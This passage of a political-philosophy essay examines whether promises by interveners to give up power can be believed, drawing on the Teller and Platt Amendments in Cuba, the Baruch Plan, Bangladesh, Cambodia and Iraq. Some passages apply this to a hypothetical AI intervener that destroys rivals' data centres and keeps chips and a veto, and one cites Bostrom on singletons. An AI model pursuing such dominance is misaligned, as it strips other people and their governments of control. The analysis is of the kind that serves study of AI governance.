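President William McKinley's plans gave people more reason to suspect that the war would end in annexation. The insurgents had asked the United States to recognise their provisional government, supply their army and blockade the coast, and expected to do the rest themselves. McKinley would not recognise their government. In *President William McKinley's Message to Congress on Cuba*, he distinguished between intervening as the ally of one side and as a neutral who imposes a compromise on both. If the United States recognised no Cuban government, its army would have nobody to hand the island to, and might end up disarming the people it had come to help. According to the U.S. Capitol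 Visitor Center's *Teller Amendment, April 16, 1898*, some members of Congress feared that the United States would annex Cuba instead of letting it become independent.

### Two votes in the Senate

Henry Teller, a senator from Colorado, drafted a resolution with two safeguards. It recognised the Republic of Cuba as the island's lawful government, and it disclaimed any intention to control the island except to pacify it. The Congressional Record for 16 April shows that the Senate considered them separately. David Turpie of Indiana proposed recognition as an amendment, which passed by 51 votes to 37. Cushman Davis of Minnesota then moved the disclaimer, and the Senate agreed to it without a roll call.

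In this disclaimer, known as the Teller Amendment, the United States said it did not mean to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction, or control" over Cuba beyond pacifying it, and that it would then "leave the government and control of the island to its people". McKinley signed the resolution on 20 April. The House had refused to recognise the Cuban Republic, so the final text in *The Teller Amendment, 1898* includes the disclaimer but does not recognise the republic.

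Opponents of recognition had respectable arguments. Donelson Caffery of Louisiana said that most Cubans lived in coastal cities and that the insurgents held none of them. John Morgan of Alabama, who had supported the insurgents for years, worried that they might make a separate peace with Spain and leave the Americans to fight alone.

Still, Davis himself, Orville Platt of Connecticut and Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Walzer counts among the champions of expansion, all voted against recognition and then let the disclaimer pass. They may have kept quiet because it looks bad to oppose a promise of freedom. But if people who want an island will accept a promise not to take it without asking for a count, the promise probably doesn't constrain them much, and an observer learns little from it. Recognition would have been a more credible signal, because it would have created a Cuban government with the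 standing to demand the island back. John Thurston of Nebraska also expected it to let the Cuban army do the fighting on land, in which case there might have been no American occupation to end.

### Whether Teller was protecting sugar beet

The motives behind the promise may also have been mixed. Farmers in Teller's state, Colorado, grew sugar beet, and if Cuba had become American territory, its cane sugar would probably have entered the country duty-free. Many accounts therefore say that Teller wanted to keep Cuba out to protect his state.

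The evidence for this is thin. Westword, a Denver newspaper, repeats the claim but dates Colorado's first beet sugar factory to 1899, the year after the amendment. The Guantánamo Public Memory Project says only that people have suggested the motive. The broader claim that the industry opposed annexation has better support. *Cuba Sugar Plantation*, an article in a university journal, reports that industry representatives lobbied against annexation to preserve the tariff. Rodríguez Beruff's *The Teller Amendment* lists competition with American sugar growers as one reason for opposing annexation, alongside racial and cultural ones.

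Teller's speeches don't fit the sugar explanation well. In *Annexation of Hawaii*, from June 1898, he wanted to annex Hawaii and keep the American flag flying in Manila. His position on Hawaii is only slight evidence against the explanation, since Hawaiian sugar already entered duty-free under an 1875 treaty. His position on the Philippines is harder to explain, because beet farmers feared Philippine sugar too. BackStory's *The Anti-Imperialist Farmer* dates their campaign for high tariffs on both Cuban and Philippine sugar to 1898. Teller also thought Cuba's rich soil ought to support 20 million people, which would be surprising if he feared competition from its crops. A senator protecting his state's farmers might not have admitted it in a speech about liberty. Sugar probably influenced some votes, but the case that it influenced Teller's is weak.

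If it did move him, that did not necessarily make the promise less reliable. A promise is easier to believe when the promiser's supporters would lose money if he broke it. But beet growers had a reason to defend only part of this promise. They wanted Cuban sugar to remain subject to the tariff, but an American naval base in Cuba would cost them nothing. Midwestern beet interests later opposed a proposal to lower the tariff on Cuban sugar, according to Financial History (2025).

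### The occupation and the Platt Amendment

Spain stopped fighting in August 1898, but the Americans governed Cuba until 20 May 1902. The National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)* credits the military government under General Leonard Wood with organising schools, putting the finances in order and making significant progress against yellow fever. But McKinley and his supporters insisted that self-rule had to wait for pacification, and Macmillan's *The Pacification of Cuba* says American officials presumed the Cubans were unfit for immediate freedom. In October 1901 Wood, who was in charge of handing the island over, told Theodore Roosevelt that Cuba would be a valuable acquisition.

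The terms of withdrawal came from Elihu Root, the Secretary of War. Senator Platt attached them to an army funding bill, which became law in March 1901. The Platt Amendment quoted the promise of 1898 and presented itself as its fulfilment. The president could now leave Cuba to its people "so soon as" they had a government whose constitution, or an ordinance attached to it, contained eight terms:

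- Cuba would make no treaty that impaired its independence and would give no foreign power a foothold on the island.
- It would take on no debt that its ordinary revenues could not service.
- The United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain a government able to protect life, property and individual liberty.
- Everything the United States had done during the occupation would remain valid.
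- Cuba would carry out plans for sanitation, partly to protect American ports from epidemics.
- The ownership of the Isle of Pines, off the south coast, would remain open.
- Cuba would sell or lease land to the United States for naval stations.
- A permanent treaty would repeat all of this.

In Teaching American History's *Senate Debate on the Platt Amendment*, one senator called these terms an ultimatum to a people who had no government except the American one. When a colleague asked him when the right to intervene would end, he answered that in his opinion it never would. The Cuban constitutional convention first refused the terms, then tried to modify them. The Americans offered a trade treaty that would open their market to Cuban sugar, and on 12 June 1901 the convention gave in, by 16 votes to 11.

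The United States intervened under these terms in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Platt Amendment, 1901* explains that the United States sent troops to keep or put friendly governments in power and to protect investments. The two countries cancelled the arrangement in 1934, after Cuban nationalism grew and criticism spread, but the United States kept its lease on the naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

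*The United States, Cuba, and the Platt Amendment, 1901*, a State Department history, concludes that McKinley's administration managed to shape Cuban affairs without violating the Teller Amendment. That is right about sovereignty, since Cuba got its own flag, president and congress. It is less clearly right about control, a word that appears twice in the promise. The United States gave up title to Cuba, meaning the legal standing of its ruler, but kept a good deal of control, meaning the power to decide what the Cuban government could do. The Cubans consented to these restrictions, but under a foreign military government that had made acceptance the condition for leaving.

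The promise still probably helped Cuba. It did not cover Puerto Rico, Guam or the Philippines, and the United States took all three from Spain after the same war. The Philippines are the most useful comparison, because they also had sugar and an army fighting for independence, and many Americans had racial objections to annexing them too. They became independent only in 1946, long after Cuba. The other annexations are also evidence about motives, because rescuing Cubans from Weyler did not require taking Guam.

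### Walzer's judgement of the war

Walzer calls American actions in Cuba from 1898 to 1901 an example of benevolent imperialism rather than humanitarian intervention. He does not object to the mixed motives. He has found no clear case of a state that sent soldiers abroad only to save lives, and he doubts that humanitarian concern is ever a government's main motive.

Walzer does not rely on the results either. The American victory allowed the people in Weyler's towns to go home, but Walzer points out that they could also have gone home if the United States had joined Spain and crushed the insurgents. Concentration was a war policy, and it would have ended with the war whoever won. This is a problem for an outcome-oriented account of right intention, which might have to give an army that fought for the oppressor some credit for a rescue.

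Walzer requires an intervener to enter, to some degree, into the purposes of the people it rescues. It need not pursue those purposes itself, but it may not stand in their way. The Cubans were suffering because they had sought independence, and the United States ended their suffering but restricted their independence. Walzer's requirement resembles Grynaviski's demand that an intervener accept the opportunities it opens to the people it helps. Walzer thinks India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 was a better example, because the Indians left quickly and imposed no political controls.

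Walzer also writes that when an intervener claims political prerogatives, as the United States did with the occupation and the Platt Amendment, "we suspect that political power was its purpose from the start". These claims seem to justify suspicion but not a firm conclusion, because the Platt Amendment came almost three years after the declaration of war, and a government can come to want power while it occupies a country. McKinley's refusal to recognise the Cuban Republic is better evidence, since it came before the fighting, but Caffery and Morgan show that one could oppose recognition for other reasons. It is also unclear whose purpose counts as that of the United States, since Teller and Root both acted for it and may have wanted quite different things.

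### Writing a promise to relinquish

The Teller Amendment had several gaps, and Root used most of them. Congress gave up "control" without listing which powers it meant, so Root could treat a say over Cuba's treaties and debts as compatible with independence. The amendment set no date for withdrawal and made it depend on pacification, but didn't say who would judge whether Cuba was pacified, which left the decision to the United States. And once the House had rejected recognition, the promise named no government entitled to receive the island.

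Suppose Congress had instead promised to withdraw within a year of Spain's surrender, to hand power to a government chosen by a Cuban assembly, and to claim no base, no right of entry and no say over Cuba's treaties or budget afterwards. Of Platt's eight terms, only the one confirming the legal acts of the occupation would clearly have been allowed. A sanitation agreement might have been allowed too, if the Cubans had been free to refuse it.

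Vagueness had some merit, because nobody in April 1898 knew how the war would end, and a fixed date could have forced the army to leave in the middle of a civil war. But a promise can set a deadline and let someone else extend it. If only the Cuban assembly could have extended the deadline, American troops would have left unless the Cubans asked them to stay, whereas under the Teller Amendment they stayed until Washington was satisfied. The American offer of 1946 to give up the atomic monopoly in stages raised the same problem, since someone had to decide when each stage was complete.

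Better wording would not have made the promise binding, because Cuba was not a party to it and a later Congress could have repealed it. But clear terms make a breach easier to recognise, and attaching a penalty has little point without them.

An AI intervener could quite easily repeat the Cuban arrangement. Suppose that after wrecking its rival's data centres it gives every country copies of its most capable models but keeps nearly all the chips needed to run them at scale. The recipients own the models, but they can't run many copies or train a successor, and in a year or two the models will be out of date. A veto over large training runs would work like the American right to intervene in Cuba, especially if it lasted until AI was "safe" and the intervener decided when that was. Somebody may need such a veto, because the next reckless programme could be as dangerous as the one the intervener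 stopped. But an international body could hold it, and an intervener that only wants protection should be willing to consider that. The intervener should therefore promise to give up the chips and the veto as well as the models, each on a set date unless inspectors it did not appoint decide that it must wait.

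## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an offer to give up the atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was working hard to build one. The American government proposed to hand over its bombs and its dangerous atomic plants under a system of international control. Unlike its 1898 promise not to keep Cuba, which it did not yet hold, this offer meant giving up something it already had.

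How much the United States would be giving up depended on how long its monopoly would otherwise last. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, usually said twenty. Stimson argued in his 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that the exact number mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be willing partners by the time they had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Groves persuaded President Truman to expect a long monopoly. If so, Truman thought he was offering something valuable. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

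### How the consultants' report became Baruch's plan

In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. In March they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

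The consultants did not believe inspectors alone could police a ban. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners meant to do with it. They proposed instead that an international authority should own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

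Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the speech he gave to the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Its main terms were these:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
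- The Authority would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.
- One of its first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
- Countries that broke the treaty would face swift punishment, and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to prevent it.
- The system would take effect in successive stages.
- Once the system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

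Unlike the consultants, Baruch tried to abolish the veto, because he thought there would be little time for debate if a country seized one of the Authority's plants. He estimated that such a country could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

He also made the American part of the bargain depend on "an adequate system of control becoming fully effective" and on approval under the American constitution. He did not say who would decide whether the system was adequate, and his speech left the stages, or a procedure for moving between them, to a future charter. Until there was a charter, the United States, as the only country with atomic bombs, would in practice judge when it was safe to surrender them, much as it had judged when Cuba was pacified.

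### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that reversed the order. The text, in a Soviet collection on the Marxists Internet Archive, has eight short articles. The parties would agree never to use atomic weapons, to ban their production and storage, and to destroy all their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. The convention would make any violation a grave crime against humanity and give each state six months to pass laws punishing offenders, but it did not provide for inspectors.

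These terms applied equally to every country, but only the United States had bombs to destroy. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, according to the press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspectors.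 The version submitted in June 1947 allowed periodic visits to mines and plants, and special visits when inspectors suspected a violation. But countries would keep their own plants, and the inspectors could only recommend action to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, the plan was effectively over. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote is weak evidence of fairness, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations at the time. Skobel'tsyn expected that any international body in charge of atomic energy would in reality be American.

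### The problem of who goes first

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought the stages were unfair. He said the Soviets had only two cards to play: the Americans didn't know how far Soviet science had progressed or what uranium the Soviets had. The United States had bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. Under Baruch's plan, Wallace complained, the Soviets would have to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. On paper, the Americans would have had to report their uranium too, but a map of Soviet mines and plants would also have shown the United States where to bomb.

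A two-step game with invented payoffs shows the difficulty. First, the Soviet Union either refuses the plan or opens its territory to the survey. Then the United States either completes the plan by giving up its bombs or quits, keeping the survey's results. It would rather complete the plan if it is sincere and quit if it is not.

| Outcome | Soviet Union | Sincere United States | Insincere United States |
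|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviets refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides complete the plan | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The Americans quit after the survey | −4 | 1 | 3 |

Let p be the probability Stalin assigns to the Americans being sincere. His expected payoff from accepting is 2p − 4(1 − p), which is better than the 0 he gets from refusing only if p is above two thirds. If p is one half, he expects to lose 1 by accepting, so he refuses.

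The offer does not raise p, because both kinds of United States will make it. Both do better if the Soviets accept than if they refuse. An insincere United States that expects a refusal has an extra reason to make the offer, because it can then blame the Soviets for the arms race while keeping its bombs.

The order of steps Gromyko proposed puts the Americans in the same position. They destroy their bombs first, and the Soviets then either keep their word or build bombs in secret. Suppose a sincere United States gains 3 if the Soviets keep their word and loses 6 if they cheat. It should agree only if it thinks the chance of Soviet honesty is above two thirds. An insincere United States, which gains only 1 if the Soviets keep their word but also loses 6 if they cheat, would need the chance to be above six sevenths. If the Americans had put the chance between those figures, their answer would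 have shown whether they were sincere. But they put it far below two thirds, so both kinds of government would have refused, and Truman's remark about the gun is almost no evidence of whether he was sincere.

Smaller steps would have helped. Suppose that in each of four rounds the Soviets opened a quarter of their territory to the survey, and the Americans then handed over a quarter of their bombs. If an insincere United States quit after the first quarter of the survey, the Soviets would lose only 1 instead of 4, so they should begin if p is above one third. If it cooperated until the last round, it would have given up three quarters of its bombs. But the quarters might not be equal in value. The first quarter of the territory might include the most important plant. The last few bombs matter more than the others if no other country has any, and the Americans would still know how to make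 more.

A halt in production was another possible first step. In October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Baruch, wrote a secret memo on whether the United States should stop making bombs. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, explains that some people thought it would be hard to convince Moscow while the American arsenal was still growing. Tolman advised against a halt. He argued that the Soviets would reply that production was continuing in secret or that the Americans had already stockpiled enough, and that resuming production later would damage American relations with other countries.

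Tolman counted this damage as a drawback, but it would also have made a halt evidence of good intent, because a government that secretly meant to keep its lead would not want to stop in public and then suffer it by starting again. His other objection was about verification, and the Americans could have met it by letting inspectors in. Goldschmidt, a former head of the French atomic energy commission, thinks the American stock was so small that the government could not have hidden a significant number of bombs.

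Inspectors would also have seen how small the American arsenal was. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and Wellerstein notes that none of them was assembled. Even a sincere government would have hesitated to reveal this to Stalin if it relied on the bomb to deter the Red Army. Accepting inspection would therefore have been a poor signal of sincerity, because sincere and insincere governments alike would have had reason to refuse it.

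### Whether the Americans meant it

Historians disagree about the sincerity of the offer, partly because the Americans involved wanted different things. Zaidi and Dafoe, who survey the historical literature, find every sign that the consultants believed their plan could work. They are less sure about Truman, who was interested enough to allow a proposal but lost interest by mid-1946 as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. Most of the dispute is about Baruch. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that he may have designed the plan as a propaganda ploy. Others say he changed the consultants' plan because he wanted to get credit as the author, protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, and leave mining to private companies.

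Those who doubt that the offer was sincere can point to what the government was doing at the time. In a July 1946 letter to Truman, reproduced on History Matters, Wallace wrote that the bomb tests at Bikini, the continued production of bombs and the search for air bases must make it look as if the Americans were "only paying lip service to peace". This is good evidence of how the offer looked from Moscow, but weaker evidence of what the Americans intended, because a sincere government that expected a refusal would also have kept producing bombs.

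Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto is stronger evidence of his intentions. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both said that abolishing it would make little difference, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. A negotiator who badly wanted an agreement might have traded this demand for something useful, but Baruch would not give it up. He may have misjudged its importance, or praised it so much in public that he could no longer retreat. But historians largely conclude that he and his team did not try harder because they preferred no deal, and years of American superiority, to a deal with further concessions.

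The official Soviet account quotes a line from Baruch's own memoirs, "Don't let us be the first to disarm!", as proof that he never wanted disarmament. But the game suggests that an American who sincerely wanted disarmament would have said the same.

Some of the private papers support the other side. In May 1946 Baruch asked the military chiefs for advice. Admiral Leahy told him to accept no limit on American bomb production until inspection had proved effective and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies (*Department of State Atomic Energy Files*). Leahy thought the bomb would be useful in negotiating those treaties. This second condition, which Baruch left out of his speech, had nothing to do with controlling atomic energy and would have turned the monopoly into a tool for other ends.

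Baruch's aide John Hancock also worried in private that Americans would not be willing to use atomic bombs on a country that broke the treaty. In *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, Hancock recalled that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war and had still not prepared, which he called the crux of the issue. His concern about enforcement suggests that he did not think the plan was only for show.

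It seems likely that Baruch would have honoured a treaty on his own terms and did not much mind failing to get one. Such mixed motives are common, but the game's two types don't capture them. He wanted safety from Soviet bombs and could see two ways to get it, one of which left his country dominant.

Stalin would probably have refused even a sincere offer, so the Soviet refusal does not show whether the American one was sincere. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

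### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

Some people in the West thought the United States should force the Soviets to accept the plan. In 1949 the military writer George Fielding Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. More surprisingly, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also supported this sort of threat. He expected that once both sides had the bomb, they would eventually fight a war far worse than the last one. He thought that while only the Americans had the bomb, they could press the Soviets into accepting international control, if necessary by threatening war.

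It is less clear whether Russell wanted the war itself. Zaidi and Dafoe quote someone who heard him speak and remembered him saying that the only way to prevent the catastrophe was for the Americans to attack before the Soviets had the bomb. But his published proposals were mostly about pressure.

Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he called the claim a Communist invention. In a 1959 BBC television interview with John Freeman, he said it was entirely true and that he did not repent of his view. He explained that he had thought the Baruch proposal extremely generous and had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviets to accept it. He had hoped they would give way, but he added that you can't threaten war unless you are prepared for the other side to call your bluff. He said afterwards that when he denied holding this view, he had forgotten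 that he ever held it.

Russell's threat would have made the United States an intervener in the full sense, using preventive force or the threat of it to stop a rival's programme. Unlike an ordinary threat to protect a monopoly, it lets the target escape by accepting a plan that ends the monopoly too. A country that wanted to dominate others would not want such a plan accepted, so the offer is a real point in favour of the intention behind an ultimatum like Russell's, but it depends on the attached plan. If the Soviets had accepted Baruch's stages under threat of bombing, the Americans could have completed the survey, announced that the controls were not yet adequate and kept their bombs. This hidden veto would have mattered even more than in a free negotiation, because the Soviets could no longer protect themselves by refusing.

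Nick Bostrom discusses the episode in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether someone with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage for a few years after 1945, or could have got one. It could have built up its arsenal and destroyed every rival programme, a hard line that he says Russell and others favoured. Or it could have used its bombs to bargain for a strong international government that would hold the atomic monopoly. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of this milder course.

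The United States did not become a singleton in either way. Bostrom suggests that human governments might hold back because they dislike staking everything on a gamble, accept some moral limits, are often unsure of their own strength, and have leaders who worry about factions on their own side. He expects an AI system with the same opportunity to have fewer of these reasons for restraint. His list is also a reason not to read too much into American restraint. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 unassembled bombs and a war-weary public, and it faced a large Soviet army in Europe, so it had good reasons not to start a war whatever its intentions were.

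### What to look for in an offer

If a sincere and an insincere monopolist would both offer to disarm last and refuse to disarm first, an observer trying to tell them apart should ask what the monopolist would lose if the deal collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have left after the survey with all its bombs and better information than before. It would have had more to lose later, because Baruch kept the consultants' idea of spreading plants over several countries. Once some of those plants stood on Soviet soil, an American government that walked out would have left the Soviets with part of the means to make a bomb. An insincere government would want to delay that stage for as long as it could. Stalin could therefore have learned more about American intentions from the date of the first transfer the Americans could not reverse than from the promise to dispose of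 the bombs at the end, but Baruch gave no such date in his speech.

It also matters who decides that a stage is complete. A monopolist can sincerely fear that a biased or careless judge will declare the controls adequate too soon. That fear is a reason to argue, perhaps at length, about who the judge should be, but little reason to leave the choice unsettled. Leaving it unsettled suits a government that wants to keep its options open.

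These signs are evidence about the offer's drafters only if they understood what they were drafting. Baruch may have been stubborn about the veto because he was confused. Confusion is less likely if an adviser explains the problem and the government still won't change the clause. Wallace did explain the problem of the stages to Truman, but a president who already distrusted the Soviets could have rejected his advice in good faith.

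An AI intervener that has wrecked its rival's data centres could make an offer much like Baruch's, promising to share its systems once inspectors have surveyed everyone else's chips. The rival would be in a worse position than Stalin, who could turn down a bad offer and build his own bomb, which took him another three years. If the intervener can strike again, the rival doesn't have that option, and its acceptance would show only that it had no alternative. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, whereas atomic weapons stop adding much to a country's power once it can retaliate after any attack. An intervener may therefore gain more by delaying each stage by a year than the Americans could have gained from a few more bombs. Before its rival had much reason to believe the rest of the offer, the intervener would have to give up something it could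 not take back, such as a share of its own chips held on foreign soil.

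## India in East Pakistan in 1971: judging mixed motives by conduct

Walzer's preferred example of a humanitarian intervention is India's invasion of East Pakistan in December 1971. The invasion ended a massacre there, but it also benefited India greatly by splitting its main rival in two. Walzer does not think India's motives were pure, so he judges the war by what India did during it and afterwards.

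Pakistan then had two halves, about 1,600 kilometres apart, with India between them. The west had most of the power, although most of the people lived in the east. A party that wanted self-government for the Bengalis of the east won the national election of December 1970, and on 25 March 1971 the government sent the army against them. Walzer writes that officers carried lists of political, cultural and intellectual leaders to kill. The army also tried to wipe out their followers, such as students and activists, and soldiers burned, raped and killed well beyond these groups.

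Nobody knows how many people died. Bangladesh, the former East Pakistan, says three million. A Pakistani commission of inquiry accepted only 26,000, and many outside estimates are several hundred thousand. India counted nearly ten million refugees on its soil by the end of the year, while Pakistan acknowledged about two million.

India sheltered and armed Bengali guerrillas for months, and its own troops were crossing the border by late November. On 3 December, Pakistan bombed Indian airfields and India began a full invasion. The Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December, and the Indian army withdrew in mid-March 1972.

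### What India gained

In the war, Pakistan lost the territory where more than half its people lived, and India no longer had a hostile army on both sides. The refugees could go home, which relieved India of an enormous expense. Walzer adds the less obvious advantage that India, by leaving early, avoided responsibility for a desperately poor country whose politics were likely to be unstable for a long time.

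India's delegate told the UN Security Council that on this occasion his country had only the purest of motives. That is hard to believe, but Walzer's judgement of the intervention doesn't depend on its being true. He thinks India's various motives "converged on a single course of action" that the Bengalis also wanted. The Bengalis could not be safe while the Pakistani army ruled them, so any rescue would also divide Pakistan.

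Similarly, the strike on the rival's data centres removes a competitor along with the danger. But India's victory created a new state that could say no to India, whereas the strike creates no new centre of power.

### Whether self-interest prolonged or distorted the war

Walzer believes that the legitimate aims of a war also set its limits. Once an army has achieved those aims, it should stop fighting, and soldiers who die after that point die needlessly. This gives a fairly practical test for mixed motives. A government may hope to profit from a rescue, as long as that hope does not prolong the war or change its purpose.

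India does well on this test. It recognised a Bangladeshi government on 6 December, three days into the war, whereas McKinley had refused to recognise the Cuban one. It stopped fighting in the west the day after Pakistani forces surrendered in the east, though it was winning. Its troops left after the new prime minister, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, asked for their withdrawal. A few days later the two countries signed a friendship treaty in which each promised not to join a military alliance against the other. The treaty limited Bangladesh's foreign policy, but unlike the Platt Amendment it bound both sides equally and gave neither a right to intervene.

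Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States feared that India would go on to break up West Pakistan and had sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, so India had a selfish reason to stop when it did. The early departure is also ambiguous because, as Walzer points out, occupying Bangladesh would have been expensive and thankless. He more or less concedes the ambiguity when he remarks that "circumstances sometimes make saints of us all". Suppose a generous Indian government would have left within four months with probability 0.95 and a greedy one with probability 0.85. An observer who began with even odds should then be only 53% confident that the government was generous.

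The test is also of little use for judging the months before the war. The killing began in March and India invaded in December. Its generals wanted to wait until the monsoon was over and snow had closed the mountain passes to China. A government that cared only about the Bengalis might also have waited, because a failed invasion would have saved nobody. But self-interest can distort a rescue by delaying it as well as by prolonging it, and many people died during the delay.

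### How much the just cause must count

The mixed-motive account, as Grynaviski describes it in *Intending war rightly*, does not specify how large a part the just cause must play. An Indian minister who cared mostly about the refugees and a little about weakening Pakistan would have voted for the same war and the same withdrawal as a minister with the opposite priorities.

Walzer could reply that he doesn't need to know the proportions of an intervener's motives. He thinks motives are especially hard to measure in a liberal democracy, where a government's mixed motives reflect a society's many interests. He requires the intervener to respect the purposes of the people it rescues, and an observer can check whether it does.

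This seems a good reply as long as the motives favor the same actions. Conduct shows which motive is stronger only when they conflict and the government has to choose. In Bangladesh they hardly conflicted, which is why the rescue went well and why it reveals so little about India's motives. After a halt to dangerous AI, they would probably conflict within a few years. Once other countries could build such systems safely, protection would no longer require a monopoly, but profit still would. The intervener's good motives might have been strong enough for the strike but too weak to make it give up the monopoly.

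### Vietnam and the Khmer Rouge

Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia is harder to judge by Walzer's signs. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975, killed between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people and raided Vietnamese villages. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took the capital on 7 January 1979. It said it was defending itself, but it also set up a friendly government and kept troops in Cambodia until September 1989.

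Vietnam's army stayed in Cambodia for over ten years and chose its government, so Vietnam plainly claimed political prerogatives. Yet Walzer's essay *The politics of rescue* lists Vietnam in Cambodia alongside India in East Pakistan as a justified humanitarian intervention. He writes that the purpose of such interventions is only to stop acts that shock the conscience of humankind, and Vietnam did stop them.

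The international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler defends this kind of verdict in *Saving Strangers* (2000), arguing that an intervention made for security can still count as humanitarian if it saves people and neither the intervener's motives nor its methods undermine that result. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer similarly argues in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) that self-interest is acceptable unless it conflicts with the interests of the people in danger. He points out that murderous governments tend to be bad neighbours, so a state that attacks one in self-defence may save that government's victims as a side effect.

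Vietnam's long stay in Cambodia matters for Wheeler's condition that the motive not undermine the humanitarian result. The Khmer Rouge survived in camps near the Thai border and kept fighting, and most governments continued to let its representatives hold Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. If Vietnam had left within four months, as India did, the Khmer Rouge might have come back. But the occupation also kept a war going and gave Vietnam a dependent government next door. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the motive undermined the result, because they would have to guess what a more disinterested army would have done.

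The length of an occupation is poor evidence of motive by itself. Nardin explains in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that Walzer came to think the rule of rescuing people and then leaving was too simple. The rule suits a massacre by an outside army or a single tyrant, but where the violence comes from deep hatreds or the collapse of the state, the killing may resume as soon as the rescuers go. In his 2006 preface, Walzer accepts that anyone who had overthrown the regime responsible for the Rwandan genocide would have had to help create a new government. He thinks it would have been wise to share that job with local politicians and international agencies.

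Sharing power is better evidence of right intention than leaving quickly, because a state that wants to protect people can share power without endangering them. Vietnam would have looked better in Cambodia if it had offered to let a neutral force replace its army, even if the offer was refused. A state that halts its rivals' AI projects could for decades use Vietnam's excuse that the threat remained, because the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI will not go away.

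### Tesón and Nardin on Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq led to a dispute about whether good results and a good intention can excuse a bad motive. American and British leaders had justified the war mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons, which it turned out not to have. Tesón (2005), in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, nevertheless defended the war as a humanitarian intervention, relying on John Stuart Mill's distinction between intention and motive. For example, a man who saves a stranger to be called a hero in the local newspaper has still carried out a rescue, because he intended to save the stranger even though his motive was fame.

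In a debate that October, published as Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), Tesón imagined saving a drowning woman because she owes him $10,000. He would have done a good thing, even though he would not be an admirable person. Likewise, he argued, the war was a rescue because the invaders intended to free Iraq from a dictator and help it become something better. He would still distinguish their intention from their motive even if that motive had been to seize the oilfields.

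Tesón notes that the political theorist Terry Nardin agrees with him that intention, not motive, makes an act humanitarian. But Nardin objected that overthrowing a tyrant is a different intention from rescuing people from a massacre, and Saddam Hussein's worst massacres were long over by 2003. Tesón also defended the war as part of a strategy for making the United States safer by spreading democracy. Nardin replied that this replaced concern for the victims with concern for the intervener, and that it let one dominant country decide for everyone when to use force, which he called imperialism. In *Of Tyrants and Empires* (2005), Tesón agreed to be called a "humanitarian imperialist" if that meant wanting the dominant power to advance freedom, human rights and democracy.

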